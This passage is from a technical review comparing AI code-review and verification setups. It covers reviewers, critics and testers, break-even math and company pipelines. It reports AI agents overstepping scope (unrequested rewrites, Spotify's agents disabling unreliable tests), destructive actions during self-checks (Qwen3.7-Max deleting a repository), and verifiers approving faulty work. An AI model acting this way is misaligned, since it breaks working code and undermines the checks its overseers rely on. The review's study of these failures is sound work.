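The original instruction told the fixer to fix the issues the review identified. Imbue also tried softer versions, such as telling it to address an issue only when confident or to skip anything it could not fix safely. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its severe regressions, and the exact wording made little difference. A fixer that skips doubtful issues will leave some real faults in place, so Imbue recommends that people handle the skipped issues. TeamBench's executor prompt does not give the executor similar permission to decline a request.

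### Claude and Codex as each other's reviewers

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger controlled comparison using 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed their own drafts and each other's. The reviewers could not run code or see test results.

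Unlike a TeamBench verifier, the reviewer in Xiang and colleagues' experiment produced the final program, either by returning the draft unchanged or by replacing it. The researchers tested each program before and after review, so they could directly count how many the reviewer fixed and how many it broke.

| Writer | Reviewer | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Failing drafts repaired | Passing drafts broken |
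|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Both gains on Codex's drafts are statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022). The loss from Codex reviewing Claude is only just significant (p = 0.046).

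The individual cases resemble Imbue's overreach. Codex replaced one of Claude's working solutions with a different method, which then failed. Codex also deleted a check that had protected an edge case in one of its own drafts. Claude broke one of its own working solutions by rewriting the way the code handled a boundary. Some successful reviews made much smaller changes. In one, Codex restored some deleted values in its own draft and left the rest alone. But one of Codex's few repairs to Claude's work replaced the whole method, so large rewrites aren't always harmful. Xiang and colleagues didn't measure how often the reviewers rewrote code, and they present the pattern as an interpretation.

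Some repairs had nothing to do with programming logic. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading Codex's solution. Xiang and colleagues don't say how many repairs were like this. If there were several, a simple formatting check would have achieved part of the gain.

The prompt may have encouraged unnecessary changes. The reviewer had to look for bugs, missing cases and inefficiencies, then output a complete program, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed changing. Jin and Chen found that asking for a fix along with a verdict made reviewers reject more correct code. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer decide, before writing anything, whether to intervene.

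In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), a news report on the study, Xiang drew a simpler lesson that the reviewer should always be the more capable model. The largest gain and the only loss fit that advice, but Codex's review of its own drafts added 12.9 percentage points without a more capable reviewer. The study of plan verifiers in the last section reached a similar rule, with a similar exception.

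In the successful pairing, adding Claude's review to a Codex solution raised the cost from $0.19 to $0.44 per problem and the time from 38.5 to 112.4 seconds. The result was still slightly less accurate than Claude working alone, which cost $0.23 per problem.

### The break-even rule

Whether a review raises the pass rate depends on how much work was right to begin with. Let p be the initial pass rate, F the share of wrong work that the review repairs, and B the share of right work that it breaks. After the review, the passing work consists of the right work that survived, p(1 − B), and the wrong work that became right, (1 − p)F. Subtracting the initial pass rate gives

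change in pass rate = (1 − p)F − pB.

This is positive when F − p(F + B) is greater than zero, so review helps only when

p < F/(F + B).

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same rule in a slightly different form.

When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 of the 10 wrong ones and broke 13 of the 106 right ones. F is therefore 0.30 and B is about 0.12, which puts the threshold at about 71%. Claude's initial pass rate was 91.4%, far above the threshold, so the review lowered the pass rate.

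Codex was more than twice as likely to repair a wrong draft as to break a right one. The review still did net harm because there were more than ten times as many right drafts as wrong ones. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this the base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for models that already answer most questions correctly. If 95% of drafts pass initially, a review that breaks just over 5% of the correct ones will do net harm even if it repairs every error.

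Reitich applies the rule to an older result in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school maths problems, then reviewed its own answers and ended with 183 right. Since nine answers were wrong at the start, GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine it corrected.

Newer models also change correct answers to wrong ones during review. In *SIRIS (2026)*, models judged whether errors in a simulator invalidated a research recommendation, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

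When the starting pass rate is lower, B can be much larger relative to F before review reduces the pass rate. If 30% of work is right at the start, B must be more than 2.3 times as large as F. TeamBench's teams fail most tasks, which may be one reason why some of its comparisons favour the verifier. But the rule counts only complete passes, not changes in partial scores.

### Why the threshold doesn't transfer

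Using the threshold to predict the effect of review at a different pass rate assumes that F and B stay constant. That assumption failed badly in the Claude and Codex study. Codex's own drafts had an initial pass rate of 71.6%, almost exactly the threshold calculated from its reviews of Claude, so with the same F and B, reviewing them would have barely changed the pass rate. Instead, the pass rate rose by 12.9 points, because Codex repaired 64% of its own wrong drafts and broke only 7% of the right ones.

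One likely reason is that Claude fails fewer problems, and those it does fail are probably harder, so a reviewer has fewer easy mistakes to catch. Claude repaired 79% of Codex's wrong drafts but only 30% of its own. A better writer can therefore make review less useful, because there is more correct work to break and the remaining errors are harder to repair.

The samples are also small. Repairing 3 of 10 drafts is compatible with a true repair rate between about 7% and 65%, so even if B were known exactly, the threshold could lie anywhere from about 35% to 84%.

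The material given to the reviser also affects how often it breaks correct code. Reitich had Llama 3.2, a small model, revise 357 short Python programs that already passed their tests. Given only the task and the program, it broke 28 of them, about 8%, so a request to revise can be enough to break working code even without review comments. When the prompt also included material from another model, Mistral, Llama broke 100. The added material was not a review, but the result fits Imbue's finding that more text can lead to more damage.

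To use the rule, a team has to measure F and B on its own tasks, with its own agents and prompts, and test the work before and after each review. TeamBench's published results don't include these before-and-after scores.

### Whether agents act on correct criticism

F and B depend on both the reviewer's judgement and the other agent's response, because a review comment has no effect until the other agent changes the work. That change repairs a fault if the reviewer has noticed a real one and the fix is right. It breaks good work if the reviewer has objected to something correct and the result is wrong.

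An experiment in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) shows these steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Different reviewers then judged the same answers, and Gemini revised each rejected answer once. The reviewers only read the solutions and had no code to run. The table compares Gemini reviewing itself with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company.

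| Step | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Rejected wrong answers that Gemini changed | 32 of 41 | 24 of 27 |
| Changed answers that became right | 9 of 32 | 12 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Rejected right answers that Gemini changed | 3 of 18 | 0 of 1 |
| Changed answers that became wrong | 3 of 3 | none changed |

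Gemini's self-review caught more errors but produced fewer repairs. It rejected 18 right answers but broke only three, because it ignored the other 15 rejections. Every right answer it changed became wrong. If it had acted on all 18 rejections with the same result, and had also repaired the nine wrong answers it left unchanged, it would have made 18 repairs and broken 18 right answers, for no net gain.

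Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's precision (how often its objections are right) should matter more than how many errors it finds. The experiment supports this for one executor on one set of problems. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could have rejected answers because the earlier steps were cut off.

A reviewer's precision matters little if the other agent ignores its objections. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising agents on 4,181 competition maths problems. In one, a planner, an executor and a reviewer worked in sequence. In the other, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission. All agents used gpt-oss-120b. The reviews covered maths answers, not programs, so the study doesn't test the value of running code.

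| Measure | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Criticism that led to a repair | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but its criticism seldom changed the next answer, which also protected correct answers from false alarms. Making an agent more responsive to criticism can therefore increase both F and B. The more responsive arrangement did better on these problems, but it also used about 50% more tokens and differed in who could see and approve the answer.

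Requiring the executor to acknowledge the criticism lowered accuracy to 82.5%, and only 17.5% of useful criticism led to a changed answer. The executor could comply by replying politely and submitting the same answer. Placing the criticism directly in the executor's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, but useful criticism still changed the answer only 22.7% of the time, less often than in the original pipeline. The small gain in accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to better use of criticism.

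Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with Google's Gemma 3. The separate reviewer's warnings were again more precise but had less effect. The ranking of the arrangements changed, however, so responding more to warnings doesn't guarantee better results with every model.

TeamBench's executor may accept criticism more readily than these maths agents, because it can't check the criticism against the specification. Nobody has published how often it acts on the verifier's feedback. If it rarely does, mistaken objections would do less harm, but correct ones would also fix fewer errors.

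### Checking the review before anyone edits

Another approach filters out bad objections before they reach the main agent, which edits the code. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic that checks the reviewer's comments while the code stays unchanged. The reviewer and critic exchange messages for up to five rounds. The main agent then edits the code, and a new review begins. If the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there are no faults, the process stops.

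The first test used 105 LiveCodeBench problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The agents could only read the code. The model solved 77% of the problems whether it had no review, criticised its own work, or received comments from a single reviewer. It solved 75% with two independent reviewers, 82% with three reviewers and a fourth agent that combined their comments, and 87% with a reviewer and a critic.

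The critic may not account for all of that gain, because the main agent could go through several cycles of review and editing with it, but could edit only once after a single review without it. Qiu and Gill also don't count repairs and breakages separately, so their results can't show whether the critic prevented damage or helped find more faults.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the agents had Claude Code's full tools and could run code. Adversarial Review raised the share of tasks solved from 71.6% to 75.2% and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill report no significance test. The 3.6-point gain has a margin of error of about 5.5 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent, although comparing them task by task could narrow it.

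A bug in Matplotlib shows how the critic can help. Clearing a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. Without review, the agent wrote a 45-line patch that tried to restore the settings afterwards, and it failed the tests. In the reviewed run, the reviewer made the same mistake, but the critic caught it. The main agent then wrote a patch of about 20 lines that stopped the settings from being erased, and it passed the tests.

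The opposite happened on an Astropy task to add one option to the code that writes tables. Without review, the agent solved it with 24 lines. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if someone used the reading function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The main agent added a reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. Qiu and Gill blame the wider scope but don't identify which change caused the failure.

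Agreement between two agents is also weak evidence if one gives in to the other. SWE-PRBench compares AI comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers. Adding a critic initially lowered the F1 score from 0.495 for a single reviewer to 0.457. F1 combines the share of AI comments that match a human's with the share of human comments found. In one case the critic endorsed the reviewer's speculation and added more. In another it raised a real bug, then withdrew the point when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code.

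Qiu and Gill then changed the prompts so that the critic had to cite code that contradicted a comment or label its objection a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern with code that confirmed or refuted the supposed bug. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the methods they tested. They had adjusted the prompts after studying failures on this benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on new code.

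Qiu and Gill did not use the evidence rule in the SWE-bench Verified runs, and it might not have prevented the Astropy failure, because a reviewer can cite real code in support of a change that nobody asked for. They suggest adding a critic that checks scope. A TeamBench verifier already has the full specification, so its prompt could require it to cite the part of the specification behind each request. The verifier could do this without permission to run code, which a critic would need if asked for a failing test. This rule would also have given the verifier a reason to drop the Django guard.

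## Reviewers that can run code but cannot edit it

If a read-only verifier makes most of its mistakes because it cannot run code, a verifier that can run code but not edit it should miss fewer faults and ask for fewer needless changes. The evidence supports part of this prediction. Running code helps reviewers find and demonstrate faults, but it can also make them more willing to approve bad work, and a careless check can break the thing it tests.

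### A critic in the live sandbox

The largest comparison, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways of adding verification to a coding agent. It used seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, with three attempts per task. Without added verification, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. For each group of designs, the table gives the range of average changes in percentage points and the cost relative to no added verification.

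| Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost (Terminal-Bench; SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | -1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08; 0.93–0.94 |
| 3 reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | -0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12; 0.85–0.89 |
| 8 requests to recheck at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | -0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76; 1.48–1.56 when the request rejects the work |
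| 4 reviews by a separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25; 1.00–1.04 |

The critic is a verifier with a fresh context. It reads the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs also the agent's full session. It runs its own checks in the live sandbox, the workspace where the agent did the work. It may write temporary test files elsewhere but must not change the deliverable. This ban seems to depend on the critic following its instructions, which forbid actions such as deleting files and committing code. If the critic objects, the agent revises the work once, and the harness accepts the new version without another review.

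Testing four review designs with seven models on two benchmarks gave 56 results. Accuracy rose in 45, stayed the same in six and fell in five. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 3.4 points under one design and 2.3 under another, GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 and Qwen3.7-Max lost 1.1. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi-K2.7-Code lost 1.2. Each loss is one to three runs out of about 85, so chance could explain any of them.

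Kimi gained between 13.8 and 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, and without it the four average gains fall to between 1.9 and 4.8 points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also adjusted their selection of tasks from this benchmark after seeing baseline results, partly to include tasks with room for improvement, so the gains on the full benchmark may be smaller.

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a much cheaper model than Qwen3.7-Max, yet its reviews raised Qwen3.7-Max's Terminal-Bench score by 10.7 to 19.0 points. This is hard to reconcile with the advice that a reviewer should be more capable than the agent it reviews. The critic's ability to run code may make up for its weaker judgement. But Qwen3.7-Max also gained 15.5 points when the harness prompted it to recheck its own work, which suggests that much of the improvement may not require a critic.

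More rounds of review brought diminishing returns. With one of the designs, accuracy on Terminal-Bench averaged 62.7% after one round, 65.6% with up to two and 66.1% with up to four. Allowing a second round raised Qwen3.7-Max's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

All four designs let the critic run code, so the study can't show how well the same critic would have done by reading alone. The net changes in accuracy it reports also don't show how many correct submissions the reviews broke.

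### What a failing input gives the agent

Two cases show how the critic's findings led to repairs. In one, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a regular expression, a text-matching pattern, that finds dates in log lines containing an internet address. Its pattern worked only when the date came after the address. The critic tried a line with the date first, got no match, and reported the line to the agent, which rewrote the pattern. The first rewrite failed on a similar line, so the agent kept debugging until the pattern worked and passed the grader. In a run without a critic, the same model passed 39 of its own tests but failed the grader.

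In the other case, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. Its version matched the original on the transactions it tried. The critic ran both programs on a transaction that took an account balance below zero. The Python program wrote a minus sign, which broke the fixed-width record. The COBOL program left the sign out because its balance field can't store one. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the difference, changed how the Python program formats numbers and passed the grader.

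With a finding like this, the agent knows which behaviour is wrong, what should happen instead and when the repair is finished. A general worry, such as "this may fail on unusual input", provides none of this information, so the agent has to guess what might go wrong and can keep adding safeguards without learning whether any was needed. An objection of this kind led to the unnecessary guard in the Django task.

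A concrete input also makes a mistaken objection easier to dismiss. If the agent runs the code on that input and gets the right output, it can leave the code alone. This works only if the critic is right about the expected output.

A reader could in principle have found either fault without running code. The pattern and the task together show that the order of date and address matters, and someone who knows COBOL well could predict the missing minus sign. In another run, MiniMax found the same fault in its pattern by itself after the harness told it to keep working. Running code made these faults easier to find and demonstrate, but it did not supply any fact that was missing from the files.

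### Asking an agent to inspect or to run

One of the requests to recheck at the end told the coding agent to reread its changes, and another told it to run them and read the output. Both messages were delivered in the same way. Rereading raised accuracy by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. Running the changes raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench but lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

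This is only a weak test of execution, because an agent told to reread can still run its tests, and one told to run its work may repeat a test that has already passed. Delivering the request to run as a system message, the channel for standing instructions, raised the gains to 4.5 and 1.5 points. The form of the message therefore mattered about as much as whether it asked the agent to reread or to run its work.

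A blunter request is more relevant to whether reviews damage correct work. The harness told the agent that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no check had taken place. When this came as a user message, the agent then changed files in 86–96% of the Terminal-Bench runs that received it, depending on the model, compared with 38–66% after a request to reread. Some of these changes may have been to test files.

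Even so, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified, though Kimi's fell by 4.8 points on Terminal-Bench. Unfounded rejections apparently don't have to ruin much correct work when the agent, unlike TeamBench's executor, can both reread the full task and test its changes.

### The same judge with and without tools

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, come closer to varying only whether the reviewer can run code. They gave models a programming-contest problem and one program, and asked whether the program was correct. A model that rejected the program also had to write a short script producing an input that would make it fail. Two models did the task both with and without a sandbox for running code.

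One set of programs came from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests, and a third of them were correct. Every program in the other set was faulty. The last two columns combine the results for easy and hard programs in each set, weighted by the number of programs of each kind.

| Model | Could run code | Faulty programs for which it found a failing input | Right verdicts, mixed set | Faulty programs rejected, all-faulty set |
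|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | no | 16.1% | 65.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | yes | 40.6% | 71.4% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | no | 31.3% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | yes | 57.8% | 83.2% | 63.9% |

Both models found many more failing inputs and judged the mixed set more accurately when they had a sandbox. Without one, Qwen did no better than rejecting everything, which would have been right about 67% of the time.

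On the all-faulty set, however, running code raised both models' false-accept rates, from about 13% to 31% for Qwen and from 27% to 36% for DeepSeek. Many of these faults were subtle. About two-thirds of the programs had passed the contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. The models probably ran a few tests, saw no failure and approved the programs as a result. Letting verifiers run code could therefore worsen TeamBench's false-accept problem on tasks with well-hidden faults.

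The tool-using versions also took many steps, while the others answered once, so extra computation may explain some of the difference. The programs were short and self-contained, with none of the environment problems in larger projects that a reviewer can't resolve by reading alone.

A reviewer's skill at choosing tests matters as well as its permission to run them. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen to find inputs that make programs fail, using the same sandbox. Its success rate at finding these inputs rose from 40.6% to 62.7%, and its accuracy on the mixed set rose from 71.4% to 87.4%. In a trial that rewarded only the verdict, the model almost stopped using its tools, and its calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one.

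They also tested which kind of feedback helps another model repair a program. That model received the trained verifier's verdict with a written explanation of the fault, the script that generates a failing input, or both. The explanation led to higher scores than the script in 10 of 12 comparisons. On the hardest problems, for example, gpt-oss-120b averaged 32.8 points out of 100 with the explanation, 26.3 with the script and 30.4 with both.

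This weakens the case for failing inputs but doesn't overturn it. The fixer got only the script's source code, with no statement of the correct output, while the critic in the regular-expression case also explained what was wrong. Failing inputs can also help filter out bad objections. When three competitive programmers checked 400 of the verifier's explanations, its inputs had broken the program for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. Blocking any objection without a working input would stop most bad objections, but also more than a quarter of the good ones.

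A smaller ablation outside program repair had a similar result. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that checks the claims in research papers. On 28 papers with code, removing the part that runs the code raised the system's rate of wrongly treating claims as supported from 6.5% to 8.0%. The effect is small, perhaps partly because some of the code would not run in either condition.

### A tester that cannot see the code

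In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026), the tester could run the program but could not read its source, the reverse of TeamBench's restriction. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, which simulates how structures behave by dividing them into small pieces. A coder wrote each program and could also run it. The tester wrote tests from the specification, ran them on the compiled program and kept them for later versions. It sent the coder written comments and the names of the failing tests, and only it could approve the final submission.

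Each pair of models attempted every task five times. The table compares them with the same coder answering once, without running anything.

| Coder | Tester | Correct programs | Chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | none | 70 of 85 | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 of 85 | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | none | 74 of 85 | 79.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 75 of 85 | 84.7% |

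The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds was 97.6% with Astra as coder and Fable as tester, and 91.8% with the roles reversed. These results are strong, but they don't show how much the tester contributed, because adding it also let the coder run and revise its own program. Hamdi and colleagues did not test Astra or Fable as a single agent with those abilities. With Fable as coder, the tester and the added abilities together produced only one more correct program out of 85.

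Running code did not prevent false accepts either. Sixteen of the 170 final programs were wrong, and the tester had approved all sixteen, since no program could be submitted without its approval.

In one case, independent tests exposed errors that a comparison with a known solution had missed. Fable's program for simulating a rubber-like material matched that solution almost exactly, but it failed seven of the 15 tests Astra ran with other loads and meshes. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved the whole boundary of the object by the same amount, which should move every interior point equally, and found one that moved wrongly. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 accumulated tests and the benchmark's own checks.

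Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 wrong programs from single agents that could run code. In 73.1% of them the agent had tested too narrow a range of cases, and in 28.5% the tests shared an error with the program. A separate tester can help with both, but only if it chooses better cases and doesn't make the same mistake.

### When a check damages the work

Some systems can't be tested without changing them. One Terminal-Bench task requires a server that publishes web pages whenever someone uploads a new version to a code repository, so a realistic test has to upload something. Kimi did this while rechecking its finished work, left its test text on the published pages and failed. Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that publishes the pages. It rebuilt both but still failed. Each model passed the task in a run where it wasn't asked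 to recheck its work.

In these runs the coding agents were checking their own work. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that caused similar trouble. In a task involving a Windows virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop, the reviewer's keyboard and restart tests disturbed a working desktop. Another agent restored the picture on the screen but reported that the interface was still stuck. The official checks passed anyway, so the score did not reflect the damage.

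The same harness also produced two precise repairs. In one, the reviewer redrew text from a 3D printer's instructions and saw that a capital Z should be lower case. In the other, a database query returned rows that looked right, but two columns held text instead of whole numbers. The reviewer asked for only those changes, and both tasks passed.

The harness solved 83 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at $2.17 each, and Joshi and colleagues also tested it on clinical answers, web applications and drug-discovery questions. On Terminal-Bench, its reviewer could edit files as well as run commands, and follow-up work was rare, with more than one worker task in only two of the 89 runs. The study did not test the harness without the reviewer, so it doesn't show how much the reviewer contributed. On a sample of 74 SWE-bench Pro tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 82.4% in the harness and 81.1% without it, a difference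 of one task. On 53 clinical questions, where no agent ran code, the harness raised Fable's average score by 19.9 points, but the median change was a loss of 1.5.

Running code also takes time. In one Terminal-Bench run, the critic confirmed that a program did not finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before completing the repair.

Telling the verifier not to change the deliverable reduces the risk of damage but can't remove it, because an ordinary test command may change files or a running service. Giving the verifier a disposable copy is safer because it protects the original files and local services, though not an outside database or payment system that the tests contact.

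### The missing experiment

None of these studies has one reviewer check the same finished work with and without permission to run code, and then counts what the resulting changes fix and break. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the agent that fixes the code. Three coding agents each attempted 200 bugs twice, once with normal access and once with instructions not to run tests and without the project's dependencies installed.

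The outcome was the same with and without execution in 547 of the 600 pairs. The agent succeeded only with execution in 29 pairs and only without it in 24. Execution therefore raised the overall success rate by less than one percentage point, a figure that hides the changes in both directions. Self-written tests were again a poor guide to whether a patch was correct. In 80 cases, Claude Code tested its patch but failed in both conditions, and in 65 of these at least one of its own test runs had passed. The same was true of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in all 52 such cases.

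A reviewer with a fresh context might make better use of the ability to run code. To test this, a researcher could save the executor's first submission on each task and give each of four groups an identical copy.

| Group | What the verifier can use | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Specification, code and the executor's logs | The starting point for comparison |
| Read, with a trusted log | The same, plus the executor's tests rerun by the harness | The value of reliable evidence |
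| Run | The same, plus any command in a disposable copy | The value of choosing its own tests |
| No verifier | Nothing; the executor rechecks its own work | The value of a second attempt |

The three groups with a verifier should use the same model, prompt and number of repair rounds, and all four groups should have the same total budget. The same fixer should make the changes in every group and always be able to run code. Permissions rather than instructions should enforce the differences in what the verifiers can do, because Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task when Lin and colleagues told it not to. Half of the tasks could hide the full specification from the fixer, as TeamBench does, to show whether bad objections do more harm when the fixer can't check them.

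The grader should score every submission before and after the review to measure the repair and breakage rates, with changes in partial scores reported separately. Suppose the reading verifier leads to 60 repairs and 30 breakages, while the running verifier leads to 40 and 10 on the same submissions. Both add a net 30 correct submissions, but by the break-even rule the running verifier would be the better choice for a team whose first drafts are usually right.

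Such an experiment would need roughly 760 submissions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups, if outcomes differed in about 9% of pairs, as they did in the study by Lin and colleagues. Measuring breakages also requires many submissions that start out correct, so tasks that the executor passes about half the time would be more useful than TeamBench's hardest ones.

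## Human verifiers and pipelines in use

Experiments that use only models as agents can't show whether a person would do better as verifier. Kim and colleagues looked at this in a small pilot where people attempted TeamBench tasks on a website that gave each role the same files an agent would get. The researchers later ran the finished files through the usual graders.

| | One person alone | One person with two agents | Three people |
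|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 17 | 11 |
| Different people | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Median length | 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Median number of actions | 6 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass verdicts | not recorded | 16 of 17 | 11 of 11 |
| Passed the grader afterwards | 1 of 12 | 4 of 17 | 0 of 11 |
| Median partial score | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Mean partial score | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

In the mixed sessions, agents planned and coded, and a person verified the work. Most people approved the work almost at once, and nine of the 17 sessions took less than three minutes. At least 12 of the 16 approvals were for work that failed the regrading. In a survey after each session, people rated how often they had overridden the grader, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the rating was 3 or higher in nine of the 17 sessions. The website therefore probably showed participants some grading result, which TeamBench's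 model verifiers never see, and some people approved the work anyway.

The three-person teams put in much more effort, but their verifiers sent the fewest messages (a median of five, compared with eight for planners and ten for executors) and approved every submission.

### How reliable the regraded results are

The pass counts are probably too low. A full pass requires every check to succeed, including a run of the Python testing tool pytest in a container, which Kim and colleagues could not fully reproduce offline. Several team submissions failed only one test, scoring between 0.86 and 0.88, and some of these may have been correct.

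Other approvals look badly wrong. The teams' mean score was 0.60 and the median was 0.83, so the five weakest submissions must have averaged about 0.3 or less. One test that couldn't run offline can't easily explain scores that low. Incomplete copies of supporting files may have caused some submissions to fail a few more checks.

The sample is also very small. Nine people made up all eleven teams, so most took part several times and the results aren't independent. Five of the teams' seven or eight tasks (the paper gives both totals) were hard or expert level. The three kinds of session covered largely different tasks, so the teams' lower scores don't show that people work worse in teams.

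Kim and colleagues' protocol includes a mixed session in outcome comparisons only if it lasted at least five minutes and the person rated how much they overrode the grader below 3. At most eight of the 17 sessions meet both conditions. Their planned full study would need at least 600 sessions, ten of each kind on each of 20 tasks.

### Whether the model alone is to blame

Participants thought the verifier was useful. Members of the three-person teams rated its value at 3.75 out of 5, about the same as the executor's efficiency (3.72) and early planning (3.69). People in the mixed sessions rated the verifier role at 3.29. Participants who worked alone gave a rating of 3.08 when asked whether a verifier would have helped, and 2.17 for more time alone.

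When team members chose the factors that had most affected the result, 17 of 32 responses included time pressure, 14 included information missing between roles, and only four included missed verification. Kim and colleagues conclude that the verifier role is valuable and that current models perform it badly. But a verifier who overlooks a fault usually doesn't know it, so these responses are weak evidence that people verified well, and the verdicts suggest that they often didn't.

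The pilot suggests that the 49% false-accept rate is not due to the models alone, because people who had the full specification but could not run code also approved incomplete work. A person could err as easily as a model when relying on the executor's account, or when forced to choose between pass and fail without enough evidence for either.

Haste or low stakes could also explain the result. Every team had a verifier, and none of the verifiers could run code. Kim and colleagues regraded only the final files, so the pilot can't show whether a human verifier's requests ever broke correct work.

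### Who can read, run and edit in company pipelines

Companies have described how engineers use verifiers, but they rarely compare results with and without one. Spotify and OpenHands have described pipelines they use, and Vercel teaches a similar design in a course. None of them reports how often a review broke correct work.

| Judge | What it receives | Can it run code? | Who edits after an objection |
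|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify's model judge (since removed) | The original request and the code change | No | The coding agent |
| OpenHands' critic | The record of the agent's messages, actions and their output | No | The coding agent, if retries are on |
| OpenHands' code reviewer | The code change and the project's review guide | No | The author of the change |
| OpenHands' testing agent | The code change, its description and the running program | Yes | The author of the change |
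| Vercel's verifier | The specification, the code change and the builder's evidence | Yes, in a fresh checkout | The builder |

### Spotify's judge

Spotify's coding agent, Honk, makes routine changes such as library upgrades across thousands of software components. Part 3 of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, published in December 2025, describes how the company checked Honk's work. Honk could read the relevant code, edit files and call a verification tool. The tool selected and ran each project's formatting, build and test commands, then returned only the important errors. It ran again before Honk opened a pull request (a proposed code change), and any failure blocked the request.

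A model then compared the change with the original request. Spotify's engineers added this judge because some agents made changes nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or disabling unreliable tests. A judge can spot such changes by reading, without running any code. The automatic checks covered the program's behaviour, so the judge didn't have to work it out from a log, as a TeamBench verifier must.

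Over thousands of sessions, the judge vetoed about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected itself about half the time, which left about one session in eight with an unresolved veto. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many vetoes were right, or whether the corrected changes were better or just more acceptable to the judge.

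According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, the team found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. The team later removed it because newer models did well enough with verification steps written into their prompts. ZenML's *Fleet-Wide Autonomous Code Migrations with AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of the same talk, mentions only that the judge had become unnecessary.

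Niklas Gustavsson, Spotify's chief architect, remembers the early judge more favourably. In an interview for Anthropic's *Office Hours*, he said it had raised the pull request success rate from roughly 20–30% to 80%.

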